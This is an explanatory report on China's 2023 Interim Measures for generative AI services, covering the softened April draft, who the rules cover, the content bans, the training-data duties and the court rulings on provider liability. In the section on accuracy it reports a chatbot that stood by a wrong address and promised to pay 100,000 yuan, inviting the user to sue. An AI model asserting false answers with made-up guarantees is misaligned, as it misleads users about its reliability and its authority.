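# China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services

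## How the rules were written, and why the draft was softened

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Measures) are China's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Since 15 August 2023, they have governed services offered to the public in mainland China. They contain 24 articles in five chapters. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) described them as "a binding national regulation, not a law". In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations below them, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules below those. The Measures are a departmental rule, so they cannot override a law.

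The word "interim" in the title marks the measures as provisional. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a general AI law. China later put that law off and kept adjusting its narrower rules instead, according to Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment.

China's internet regulator, acting alone, published a much stricter version for comment in April 2023 (the April draft). Three months later, seven agencies jointly issued the Interim Measures, which imposed lighter requirements on companies and added several promises of support.

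### The regulator and its two earlier sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and online content. According to Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the CAC's predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC is both a Party organ and a government agency, and it draws its authority from a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It expanded from cybersecurity and censorship into data protection, and then into algorithms.

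China's first algorithm rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces them to the Party's alarm over Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to pick stories. The rules require platforms to manually intervene in lists of trending topics and give users the right to turn recommendations off. They also created the algorithm registry, a state database of algorithms able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must describe how they train and use such an algorithm, name the datasets, and assess its security themselves. The state then publishes a shortened version of the entry. The registry outlasted the original concern, and Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, compares it to scaffolding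 because each later set of rules could require another entry. At early meetings about the entries, officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it.

The second set, the deep synthesis rules, covers AI-generated and AI-altered media. The CAC and two ministries signed it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. It requires labels on synthetic content, real-name registration of users and an entry in the registry.

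The deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots, since they applied to generated text, but the CAC judged them insufficient. Their drafters had deepfakes in mind, and a label is more useful on a forged video than on a chatbot that answers any question. The rules also applied only to services delivered over the internet, not to offline systems. Sheehan regards this as the CAC's normal practice of issuing a new regulation when an earlier one proves too narrow. The April draft also appears to have been planned rather than written in a panic. Fujio Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of how China balances regulation and innovation, points to its separate provisions on pre-training, later fine-tuning and human labelling of data as signs of long preparation.

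### The timetable

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | The CAC publishes the draft, in 21 articles |
| 10 May | The comment period closes |
| 23 May | An internal CAC meeting approves the Measures |
| 10 July | Date on the joint order, No. 15 |
| 13 July | Publication |
| 15 August | The Measures take effect |

China published the Interim Measures on 13 July 2023, in an order dated 10 July. Fortune (2023), writing on Friday 14 July, put the announcement on Thursday, and the law firm Zhong Lun's comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), also gives 13 July. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions, mistakenly gives 10 July as the day of publication, as does The China Project.

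The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the measures on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed and six weeks after the draft appeared. The order at the head of its official version, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also records the consent of the other six agencies but does not date it. The rewriting may therefore have been finished by late May, as Kawashima assumes, or the agencies may have kept bargaining into July.

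### What Chinese critics asked for

The April draft would have made the organisations and people offering generative AI services responsible for the truth of their training data and output. Language models routinely produce false statements, so engineers could see at once that no provider could comply. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented in China's AI policy community.

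Two of the critics spoke at a conference at Renmin University about two weeks after the draft came out, and Kawashima reports their remarks from the organisers' summary. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, argued that requiring accurate content conflicts with how generative AI works. Wu wanted regulators to stop pursuing accuracy in this early phase and target illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, objected to a blanket requirement that training data and results be truthful, for much the same technical reason.

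Not everyone wanted less regulation. In *Time to specify AI service management norms* (2023), published in China Daily two days before the deadline, Liu Feng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote about fraud, biased algorithms, fabricated news and leaks of personal data. Liu asked for laws that define the permitted scope of use, assign responsibility and punish violations, but also for a balance between technological development and social interests.

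Baidu had the most at stake, having released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft. Singer and Sheehan write that large companies, Baidu in particular, "quietly lobbied" for changes like those the scholars sought. That is plausible, but their footnote cites only a Wall Street Journal report on Ernie Bot's launch, dated 16 March, almost four weeks before the draft was published. Wu's public remarks are firmer evidence of what Baidu wanted. Sun and Zeng, relying partly on public statements, cautiously suggest that the views of Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk also mattered.

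### Seven signatures

| Agency | Field | Signed the two earlier sets of rules? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, cybersecurity, data | Both |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, industrial strategy | Neither |
| Ministry of Education | Schools and universities | Neither |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy, the 2017 national AI plan | Neither |
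| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technology industry, telecommunications | Both |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing | Both |
| National Radio and Television Administration | Broadcasting, audiovisual content | Neither |

The CAC had also issued the drafts of both earlier sets of rules alone and added co-signatories at the end, so the growth from one signature to seven in 2023 proves less than it seems to. Sheehan attributes this practice to the CAC's wish for support across the bureaucracy and help with enforcement. The mix of agencies that signed did change in 2023. Zhang treats the planning commission and the ministries of science and industry as counterweights to the CAC, since all three are responsible for promoting AI.

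Analysts attach the most significance to the planning commission, which signed second. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures partly reflects influence in China's bureaucracy, and that influence brings budgets and promotions. They conclude that the commission had begun to challenge the CAC's dominance of AI policy. Its second place is weak evidence for this, because the signatures after the CAC's follow the State Council's customary order of departments, which puts the commission ahead of the other five. The fact that it signed at all is stronger evidence. Of the seven agencies behind the Measures, it alone had signed none of the CAC's main documents on algorithms. It was not among the eight bodies that joined the CAC in issuing general guidance on algorithms in September 2021, which included the education and science ministries and the broadcasting regulator.

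Article 16 lists eight branches of government, covering the seven signatories' fields plus press and publishing, and requires each to supervise generative AI within its existing duties. It doesn't define the boundaries between their duties or name a body to settle disputes. A second paragraph directs the national authorities to develop supervision compatible with innovation and to write rules or guidelines graded by type and level of risk. The April draft had no such article; it mentioned the CAC and unnamed "relevant departments". Sun and Zeng infer that the CAC became less prominent. That is right on paper, but the CAC kept the filing procedure that determines whether a service may open to the public.

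### The articles that promote the industry

The April draft already included some support for the industry. Its Article 3, in the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, backed domestic innovation in algorithms and frameworks and encouraged the use of "secure and reliable" software and data. The final Measures expand that sentence into a principle and most of a chapter.

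Article 3 now commits the state to give development and security equal weight, and to supervise generative AI in an "inclusive and prudent" manner. The phrase was familiar to Chinese readers, and Kawashima connects it with the years before late 2020, when regulators largely left the big internet platforms alone. Article 5 encourages applications in every industry and cooperation between companies, universities and research institutes, though it also calls for output to be positive and uplifting. Article 6 is the most concrete, calling for shared computing power, public platforms for training data, the orderly release of government data and Chinese participation in writing international rules. It also adds chips to the list of "secure and reliable" products, a term Chinese procurement documents often use for domestic products.

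All of this is encouragement. The articles contain no budget or deadline, and give no company a claim against the state.

The changes to Article 1 suggest both a softer and a stricter approach. The draft was based on three laws, covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final text adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees. But it also adds national security and the public interest to the stated aims; the draft had mentioned only the healthy development and orderly use of the technology.

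### Why the text changed

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from MERICS, a German institute for research on China, credits the public comments for the softening and says the milder text showed that the CAC had listened to industry. The evidence is that the changes match what critics asked for. The draft had required accuracy, Wu and Cheng objected, and the Measures instead ask providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. But this match does not show who persuaded whom. Cheng's academy works under the industry ministry, which later signed the Measures, so Cheng's criticism may also have been the ministry's.

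*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the government's official answers to journalists, leaves out the consultation. It begins with a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, under Xi on 28 April, which called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, an environment for innovation, and the prevention of risks. The meeting took place after the draft and before the CAC's approval. Kawashima thinks it likely that the leadership had the draft in mind, and notes that two of the three phrases concern growth. He also supposes that other departments resisted the draft, an inference he draws from the timing, the new signatories and the rewritten articles. No record of the negotiations directly supports it.

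Singer and Sheehan explain the softening by wider economic and technological pressures. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, property investment was shrinking, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and American export controls of October 2022 threatened their supply of advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control over technology whenever it feels economically weak or technologically behind, and tightens it when it feels strong. In another sign of easing, the newsletter Pekingnology reported on 12 July, a day before the measures were published, that China's second-ranking leader had given the big technology companies a boost.

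A weak economy and a technological lag don't fully explain the softening. The bad figures for 2022, ChatGPT and the chip controls all came before April 2023, and the CAC still wrote a severe draft. The unemployment figure for June came after the CAC had approved the final version. These conditions can explain why the advocates of growth won the argument once they had joined it, but something else must have brought them in. The best explanation is the Politburo meeting and the involvement of the other ministries, with public critics supplying reasons and perhaps wording. This remains a reconstruction from dates and texts.

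### The Measures as a signal

Zhang is more interested in what people could learn from the result than in who won. She builds on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's view that laws work partly by informing people and coordinating their behaviour, apart from any threat of punishment. She thinks this matters especially in China, where agencies and courts answer to their superiors and watch for changes in policy. A text that rival agencies have had to agree on is better evidence of the leadership's position than a ministry's speech, which is easy to make. When a harsh draft is softened, investors, officials and judges can all see the change, and Zhang expected the officials and judges to be lenient with AI companies as a result.

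She also argues that the Measures do little to protect the public, because they largely repeat duties that other laws already impose and leave the hard questions open. For instance, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the text does not define when training infringes it. The final version also dropped the draft's ban on profiling users based on what they type.

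Her evidence comes mainly from comparing the draft and final texts, but she also cites China's E-Commerce Law as a precedent. The first draft of that law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, and most of them disappeared after lobbying by technology companies. In a shorter article, *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), she adds that the CAC cleared eight companies to launch chatbots two weeks after the Measures took effect.

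The argument is strong on what the revision communicated but weaker as a description of the whole text, because the political controls survived. Providers must still uphold the Party's twelve core socialist values, and services able to influence public opinion still need a security assessment. Kawashima accordingly reads the Measures as a balance between two camps that leaves ample room for censorship. Zhang allows for this by describing a double policy, strict on information and otherwise lenient towards industry. On that view, "little protection" refers to users, authors and people whose data is used to train a model, while the state's interests remain well protected. She also concedes that a rule with "interim" in its title is a weak promise, and that investors should discount the signal, especially in the long run.

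## Who is covered, and the exemption for non-public research

In the April draft, Article 2 applied the rules to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. The final version covers only providing the service. It also exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations, cultural bodies and similar organisations that develop or apply the technology without offering it to the mainland public. In Zhong Lun's side-by-side comparison, the word "develop" (研发) moves from the sentence on coverage to the sentence on exemptions.

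| Subject | April draft | The Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Using the technology to provide a service to the public |
| Research and internal use | No mention | Exempt while the public gets no service |
| Technology | "Algorithms, models, rules" that generate content | Models and related technologies able to generate content |
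| Services from abroad | No separate article | Article 20: the CAC can have them blocked |
| Licences and foreign investment | No mention | Article 23: other laws on both apply |

### Toner's question about research

In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University and on OpenAI's board, noted a contradiction in the draft. In the English version she quoted, Article 2 applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products. Toner thought it would be ambitious and unusual to hold researchers to such standards. Yet every later article placed its duties on providers of products and services, which seemed to leave research out. She wondered how the contradiction had arisen, and whether a later version would add rules for the stages before a product exists. The final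 text leaves researchers' work outside the Measures until it is offered to the public as a service.

Part of the contradiction came from the translation. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call that English wording misleading because in Chinese, developing a product and serving the public form a single condition. Their reading fits the grammar better, and it means that the draft, too, would not have covered a laboratory that served nobody. For a company with a public product, however, the draft did cover development, and Kawashima describes it as extending from development to service.

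In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, attribute the explicit exemption to public comments. They expected it to lighten the burden on model development and reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work. The draft had probably never covered purely private research, so the exemption mainly removed doubt about whether the rules applied to it.

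### Who counts as "the public"

The Measures do not define "the public", and the official answer to journalists about scope only repeats Article 2. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling had asked in the DigiChina collection whether the term meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses.

Article 22, in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), defines a user as any organisation or individual that generates content with a generative AI service. A business can therefore be a user, which is evidence against reading "the public" as consumers only. But the article does not specify how many customers a service must have, or how openly it must be offered, to count as offered to the public.

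According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC used its WeChat account to publish an expert opinion that supported internal use and "vertical supply", in which one organisation supplies the technology to another. Publishing the opinion suggests that the CAC agreed with it. But the opinion is not part of the rules, so a company could not rely on it as it could on an article of the Measures.

### Four domestic cases

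A laboratory that trains a model but does not release it is outside the Measures and needs no filing under them, however capable the model is. The rules are less clear for trials such as Baidu's first release of Ernie Bot to invited users, because Article 2 does not specify whether invited users count as the public. A test among a developer's own staff is not covered, but a trial with a waiting list that anyone may join looks much more like a public service.

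A bank's internal assistant is exempt as long as only the bank's staff use it, since the exemption covers applying the technology as well as developing it. If the bank puts the same assistant in its customer app, it offers a service to the public and becomes a provider. The rule is less clear for services limited to closed groups other than staff, such as a university's students or a trade association's members. Sun and Zeng had asked about a service open only to certain public institutions, and the final text does not resolve their question.

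Selling a model to another company through an API (a connection that lets the buyer's software call the model) is the hardest case. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or person that uses the technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API, and Article 2 defines "generative AI services" as services to the public. Read together, they make the seller a provider only if its offer reaches the public. That includes an API that anyone can sign up for but not a contract to supply one manufacturer's engineers, which the expert opinion also supports leaving out.

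If the buyer instead builds a public chatbot on the API, the buyer is plainly a provider, and the seller may be one too. Luo and Dan thought the draft covered both the company behind the underlying technology and the company behind the application. Toner objected that the draft would make the original developer responsible for everything, including the buyer's decisions about app design and user behaviour. The final version keeps APIs in the definition but does not divide the duties between seller and buyer. The filing system later divided them in part, through a lighter registration for applications that call an already filed model.

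The Measures do not mention open weights, the files of a trained model published so that others can run it themselves. Sun and Zeng had raised the example of a model that anyone can download and install, so the gap was known before the final version. On a plain reading, a publisher that only releases the files is not running a service and falls outside the Measures. Article 22 weakens this reading, because it covers services provided through an API "and other means". In July 2026 the CAC also announced filings for seven services that run on the user's own phone, so local operation alone does not put a product outside the rules. Those were finished features from phone makers, though, and a set of weights alone is further from a service.

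A company that builds a public service on someone else's open weights is more clearly a provider. It may struggle to comply because, as Sun and Zeng point out, many open models come without a full account of their training data, and several contributors may have modified them in turn.

### Foreign chatbots, foreign owners and foreign models

A chatbot run from abroad falls under Article 2 if it serves the public in mainland China. The draft also covered services to the public in China, and Sun and Zeng read it as applying wherever the provider was based, though they later present this reach as new in the final text. Under Article 20, which is new, the CAC is to notify the relevant bodies if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law or the Measures. Those bodies then take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking the service. Luo and Dan ask whether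 the rules bind a foreign company that does not aim at the Chinese market, and that question remains open.

Many foreign services were already hard to access from China, partly because their owners required foreign phone numbers or credit cards to keep Chinese users out. Users got around this by following online tutorials and buying accounts, and sellers offered ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao soon after its release. Sun and Zeng think such workarounds prompted the change.

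If a Chinese company builds a foreign model into its own product and offers that product to the public, it must itself comply with the rules, and the authorities can punish it under Article 21 if it doesn't, Duan and colleagues explain. App stores were already closing this route before the Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023), also of Han Kun, report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store cited the deep synthesis rules and missing licences in its explanation to developers.

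Article 23 requires providers to hold any licence required by other laws, and foreign investors to follow the laws on foreign investment. In July 2023, Duan and colleagues found no licence requirement or foreign ownership limit specific to generative AI. Limits could still apply to the business in which a company uses it, such as value-added telecommunications or online video.

Foreign companies had completed the filing by July 2026. On 15 July the CAC published a list of seven phone services, including Apple Intelligence, in a notice that Xinhua carried as *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July, according to China.org.cn's *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026). Samsung was also on the list.

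It is less certain whether any foreign-made model has passed, and the reports cited here do not confirm that one has. In October, Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reported that models from Alibaba, a Chinese company, had been cleared for use in Apple's product. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) says that Siri and Apple's writing tools can pass a request to Alibaba's Qwen, but only after the user agrees. Apple's other features, such as summaries and smart replies, may therefore run on a different model, possibly Apple's own, but the article does not identify it. China.org.cn refers to the phone makers' entries as their large models, which would make Samsung's a foreign one, but that wording is loose, and a filing in a company's name does not show who trained the model.

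### News, film and literature

Article 2 also gives priority to other state rules on using generative AI services for news and publishing, film and television, and artistic creation. Where no such rules exist, the Measures still apply to a newspaper that offers its readers a chatbot. A studio that uses a model to make a film is in a different position, because its audience receives a film and not a service that generates content. Another Han Kun overview, Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), goes too far in treating all these activities as outside the Measures.

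### What the exemption does not cover

The exemption lasts only until a developer offers its service to the public. Article 7 makes providers responsible for the data and base models they used in training, so a company that releases a service is responsible for work it did while exempt. Article 8 likewise sets rules for human labelling of data during research and development. A developer that expects to release a model has good reason to follow both articles from the start, because it may be unable to fix a badly documented dataset later.

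The deep synthesis rules have no comparable exemption. Sun and Zeng note that they apply whether the customer is an individual, a business or the public. They also apply to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Xie and colleagues list a filing duty for both providers and technical supporters where the service can sway public opinion. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool only to other businesses may therefore be exempt from the Measures but still subject to the deep synthesis rules. Those rules cover only internet services, so they don't apply to a model used only inside a laboratory. A future AI law might not be limited to services offered to the public, since Sun and Zeng found no such limit in the model law that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed in 2023.

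### Are risks before release unregulated?

Some risks exist without a public launch. A developer could lose control of a powerful model during testing, thieves could copy it, or a company could let it make harmful decisions about its own staff. The Measures require no safety test or notice to the authorities in any of these cases. The general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply, but they were not written for assessing what a model can do.

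The 2026 ethics review measures fill part of this gap. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued them on 3 April, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation. Xie and colleagues date them to March. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, public order, or life and health, even if the public will never use the result.

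Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies doing AI work must set up an ethics committee with experts in technology, applications, ethics and law. A project leader applies to the committee with a description of the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Geopolitechs interprets this as a condition for starting the project. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Its criteria include whether the system is fair and explainable, whether it can cope with extreme situations, and whether users can intervene in its operation. The committee then reviews approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

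Three kinds of development also need a second review by outside experts, which the authorities organise:

- human-machine systems with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

The committee generally reviews these projects at least every six months. Many general-purpose language models could fall into the public-opinion group, even before release. A project may not need the outside expert review if a filing or licence already covers ethics. A model that its developer never plans to release is not filed under the Measures, so it cannot skip the expert review on that basis. The measures do not specify whether a model still in development can skip the review because its developer intends to file later.

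The objection is therefore too strong for research, but it is partly right. Most projects are reviewed only by a committee inside the organisation that wants to carry them out, and the project leader has to recognise the ethical risk before applying. The review criteria don't mention model theft or set any test for dangerous capabilities. Penalties depend on other laws. Coverage of internal use is even less certain, because the ethics measures govern "science and technology activities". A company that develops its own assistant may well fall under them, while a bank that buys one for its staff may not.

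## What the rules demand of training data, outputs and providers

Once a service opens to the public, its provider must meet the duties in Article 4 and Articles 7 to 15 of the Measures. The April draft framed many of these duties as guarantees. Output had to be true, training data had to be accurate, and providers had to keep banned answers from recurring. The final text changed most of the quality guarantees into duties to make an effort. It kept the bans on political content absolute and widened some of them.

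### Banned content and the twelve values

Article 4 begins with the core socialist values, which the Communist Party set out at its 2012 congress. Four describe the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony), four society (freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law) and four the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness). The Party decides what the words mean, so "democracy" here does not imply competitive elections.

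The draft required generated content to "reflect" these values. The Measures instead require everyone who provides or uses a service to "uphold" them. The old wording applied to each output, and it is hard to see how a recipe or a few lines of code could reflect patriotism. The practical difference is probably small, because the same clause goes on to ban specific content:

- calls to subvert the state or bring down the socialist system;
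- threats to China's security and interests, and damage to its image abroad or at home;
- support for splitting the country, and anything that weakens its unity or social stability;
- propaganda for terrorism or extremism, and hatred of or discrimination against ethnic groups;
- violent, obscene or pornographic material;
- false and harmful information.

Zhong Lun's comparison shows that the final list adds national security, the nation's image and social stability, and drops the draft's catch-all for content that might disrupt the economic or social order. The draft also banned "false information" outright, while the final text bans "false and harmful information" as an example of content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, so a chatbot's answer no longer falls into a banned category merely because it gets a date wrong.

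Most of these rules repeat older censorship law. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University pointed out in DigiChina's collection that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014, with the same lists of prohibited material and the same liability for large service providers. But companies now have to control a different kind of content. A social network can search users' posts for forbidden terms and delete them, whereas a chatbot generates each answer when a user asks for it and can express a forbidden idea in words that are on no list. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, concluded that keyword censorship would not work for generative AI and that the CAC was pushing companies towards "political alignment" of the models themselves. Developers would have to choose training data carefully, add guardrails around sensitive topics, and have people rate answers so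 that further training favours the acceptable ones. Triolo also saw a commercial risk, since heavy guardrails make answers predictable and dull.

Besides censorship, the draft contained rules on privacy, transparency, discrimination and redress. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, noted that these resembled principles that democracies promote. The draft combined them with political content rules and vague terms that gave regulators wide discretion, and it did not cover the government's own use of AI. He concluded that high-level principles can serve an authoritarian state as easily as a democratic one, and that the result depends on institutions and oversight. The revision supports the first part of his conclusion, because when the CAC and the other agencies softened the text, they cut several protections for individuals, including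 the ban on profiling, and kept the political controls.

O'Shaughnessy also criticised a draft article that prohibited discriminatory output based on a user's race, nationality or sex, because he considered compliance technically impossible to guarantee. The Measures drop that article but keep a duty to take "effective measures" against discrimination when designing algorithms, choosing data, building models and providing services. They also add health to the protected characteristics. The Chinese text deletes the separate word for race (种族) and leaves ethnicity (民族), although AGORA's English translation still lists both.

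### Accuracy

The draft's most contested sentence required generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer of a language model can promise that. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text, without checking whether that text was true. If the training data rarely mentions a small college's second campus, the model can still produce a plausible but wrong address for it, because addresses usually follow questions of that kind. The industry calls such errors hallucinations. Letting the model look up documents before it answers makes these errors less common, but the documents may be wrong and the model may misread them.

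Kimball Chen, another DigiChina contributor, added that the draft never defined truth. An answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence is correct. Sheehan observed on DigiChina that the truth requirement also made little sense for pictures, since the drafters evidently had chatbots in mind.

After Baidu and others objected, the accuracy clause became a duty to take effective measures, "based on the characteristics of the service type", to make services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. This wording lets a regulator expect more from a medical assistant than from a story generator. The clause doesn't define "effective", and a court gave the first useful guidance on what it means.

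In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted on its answer, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so the chatbot could not make a binding declaration, and that its promise did not bind the company either. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court also declined to treat generative AI as a "product", which would have brought in strict liability (liability without fault). The judges instead assessed the provider's care, and found that it had warned users that answers could be wrong and had used the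 industry's usual techniques to improve reliability. Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026, but Chambers reports that the court published the case on 29 December 2025, so the ruling must be slightly older.

### Training data

Article 7 governs the data used for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or images, and for later fine-tuning. The final version relaxed some of the draft's requirements more than others.

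| Subject | April draft | The Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Provider responsible for the legality of its data sources | Use data and base models from lawful sources |
| Intellectual property | Data must contain no infringing content | Must not infringe others' lawful rights |
| Personal information | Consent, or another ground in law | The same |
| Quality | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |

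Only the requirement in the last row changed from achieving a result to making an effort. Sun and Zeng attribute the change to developers' dependence on internet data, whose accuracy nobody can guarantee. A provider that trains on stolen data still breaks the rules, however hard it tried to avoid using such data.

The draft's intellectual property clause applied to the contents of the dataset, so a single pirated novel among billions of pages would have breached it. The final clause applies to the provider's conduct, which leaves room to argue that training on a copyrighted work does not infringe the author's rights. Chinese law has not settled that question, and the Supreme People's Court left it out of its September 2026 guidance on AI disputes. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said opinions had differed too widely during drafting, according to China Youth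 Daily's report, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

Under Article 6 of the court's guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), training on personal information that people have published themselves, or that is otherwise lawfully public, generally does not infringe their rights. The use must stay within a reasonable scope, and the person must not have expressly refused. If the use would significantly affect the person, the developer needs consent wherever the law requires it. Judges are to consider how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it. This makes the consent rule in Article 7 of the Measures much easier to comply with, since few developers could contact everyone whose name appears on a public web page.

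Toner predicted in April 2023 that the draft's demands would leave Chinese groups struggling to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals. She thought it possible, but less likely, that strict rules would instead force them to build better filtering tools. Her prediction depended heavily on the draft's guarantee of accuracy, which the CAC withdrew before it took effect, so later events cannot confirm or refute her forecast.

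Article 8, on human labelling of data, is stricter than it was in the draft. Labellers mark up examples or rate a model's answers, and developers use this work to teach the model which answers to prefer. The draft already required clear rules, training for labellers and spot checks. The Measures add assessments of labelling quality, supervision of the work, and training that raises labellers' awareness of the law. Labellers' ratings help determine how a chatbot handles political questions, so the article supports the content rules as much as it supports accuracy.

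### Who answers for an output

The draft held a provider responsible as "the producer" of whatever its product generated, but that term has no settled meaning in Chinese law. Article 9 of the Measures replaces it with "producer of online information content", a term from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content. Those rules distinguish producers, who create or publish content, from the platforms that carry it and from users. Sun and Zeng find this category an awkward fit for providers, because a chatbot's answer depends on the user's prompt as well as the company's model. Article 9 also requires a service agreement with registered users, but Sun and Zeng argue that a provider cannot use the agreement to shift all its liability to users.

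Toner objected that the draft would hold an API supplier liable for its customers' choices. The final text did not directly address this objection, but the courts have begun to do so.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled first, in February 2024. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had sued a website that let users generate pictures of the character with another company's model. The court held that the website had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character, and ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan and block prompts that led to such images. It relied on duties in the Measures to judge whether the operator had been careless. The website had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement, and did not label its pictures. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data because the operator had not trained the model.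 The ruling gives API suppliers some reassurance, but the licensee had not sued the supplier and the court did not rule on its liability.

The sum was small. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu Wei, a law professor in Shanghai, argues for keeping awards low when the injury is to someone's reputation or privacy, because the provider is usually only negligent and few people see what a chatbot tells one user. He prefers remedies such as a correction sent to the users who saw the false statement.

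Providers can lose hallucination cases. In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported that the court had ruled for a person whose reputation was damaged by false output, again without applying strict liability. The Hangzhou user had complained of a wrong address, while the Nanjing claimant had been defamed, and that difference in harm may explain much of why the outcomes differed.

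The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 gives judges a common approach to AI disputes. Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document, not a formal interpretation of the law. It therefore guides courts in applying existing statutes without creating new ones. Under Article 3, a provider is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges weigh how autonomous the system is, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee the harm.

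Article 7 of the opinion deals with output that injures someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The injured person notifies the provider, giving their real identity and preliminary evidence. If the provider doesn't act promptly, for example by stopping the output, it is liable for the damage. A user who deliberately prompts a model into producing infringing content is also liable, and the provider is liable alongside that user if it ignores a notice. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said in a CCTV report, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), that the reason for this rule is that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer in advance, but can act once notified.

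This is the "safe harbour" that Chinese law gives internet platforms. However, the court's newspaper reports in *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that judges may still hold a provider liable without any notice if it knew or should have known of an obvious infringement. That exception comes from the Civil Code and has no separate article in the opinion, so how broadly it applies will depend on later cases.

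In copyright cases, China Youth Daily reports, judges are to set each party's liability according to its control over the output and its duty of care, looking at who supplied the training data, who profited and what precautions each party took. The claimant has to show that the AI produced the content and that the content closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. A company that kept poor records under Article 7 of the Measures may therefore lose for lack of proof.

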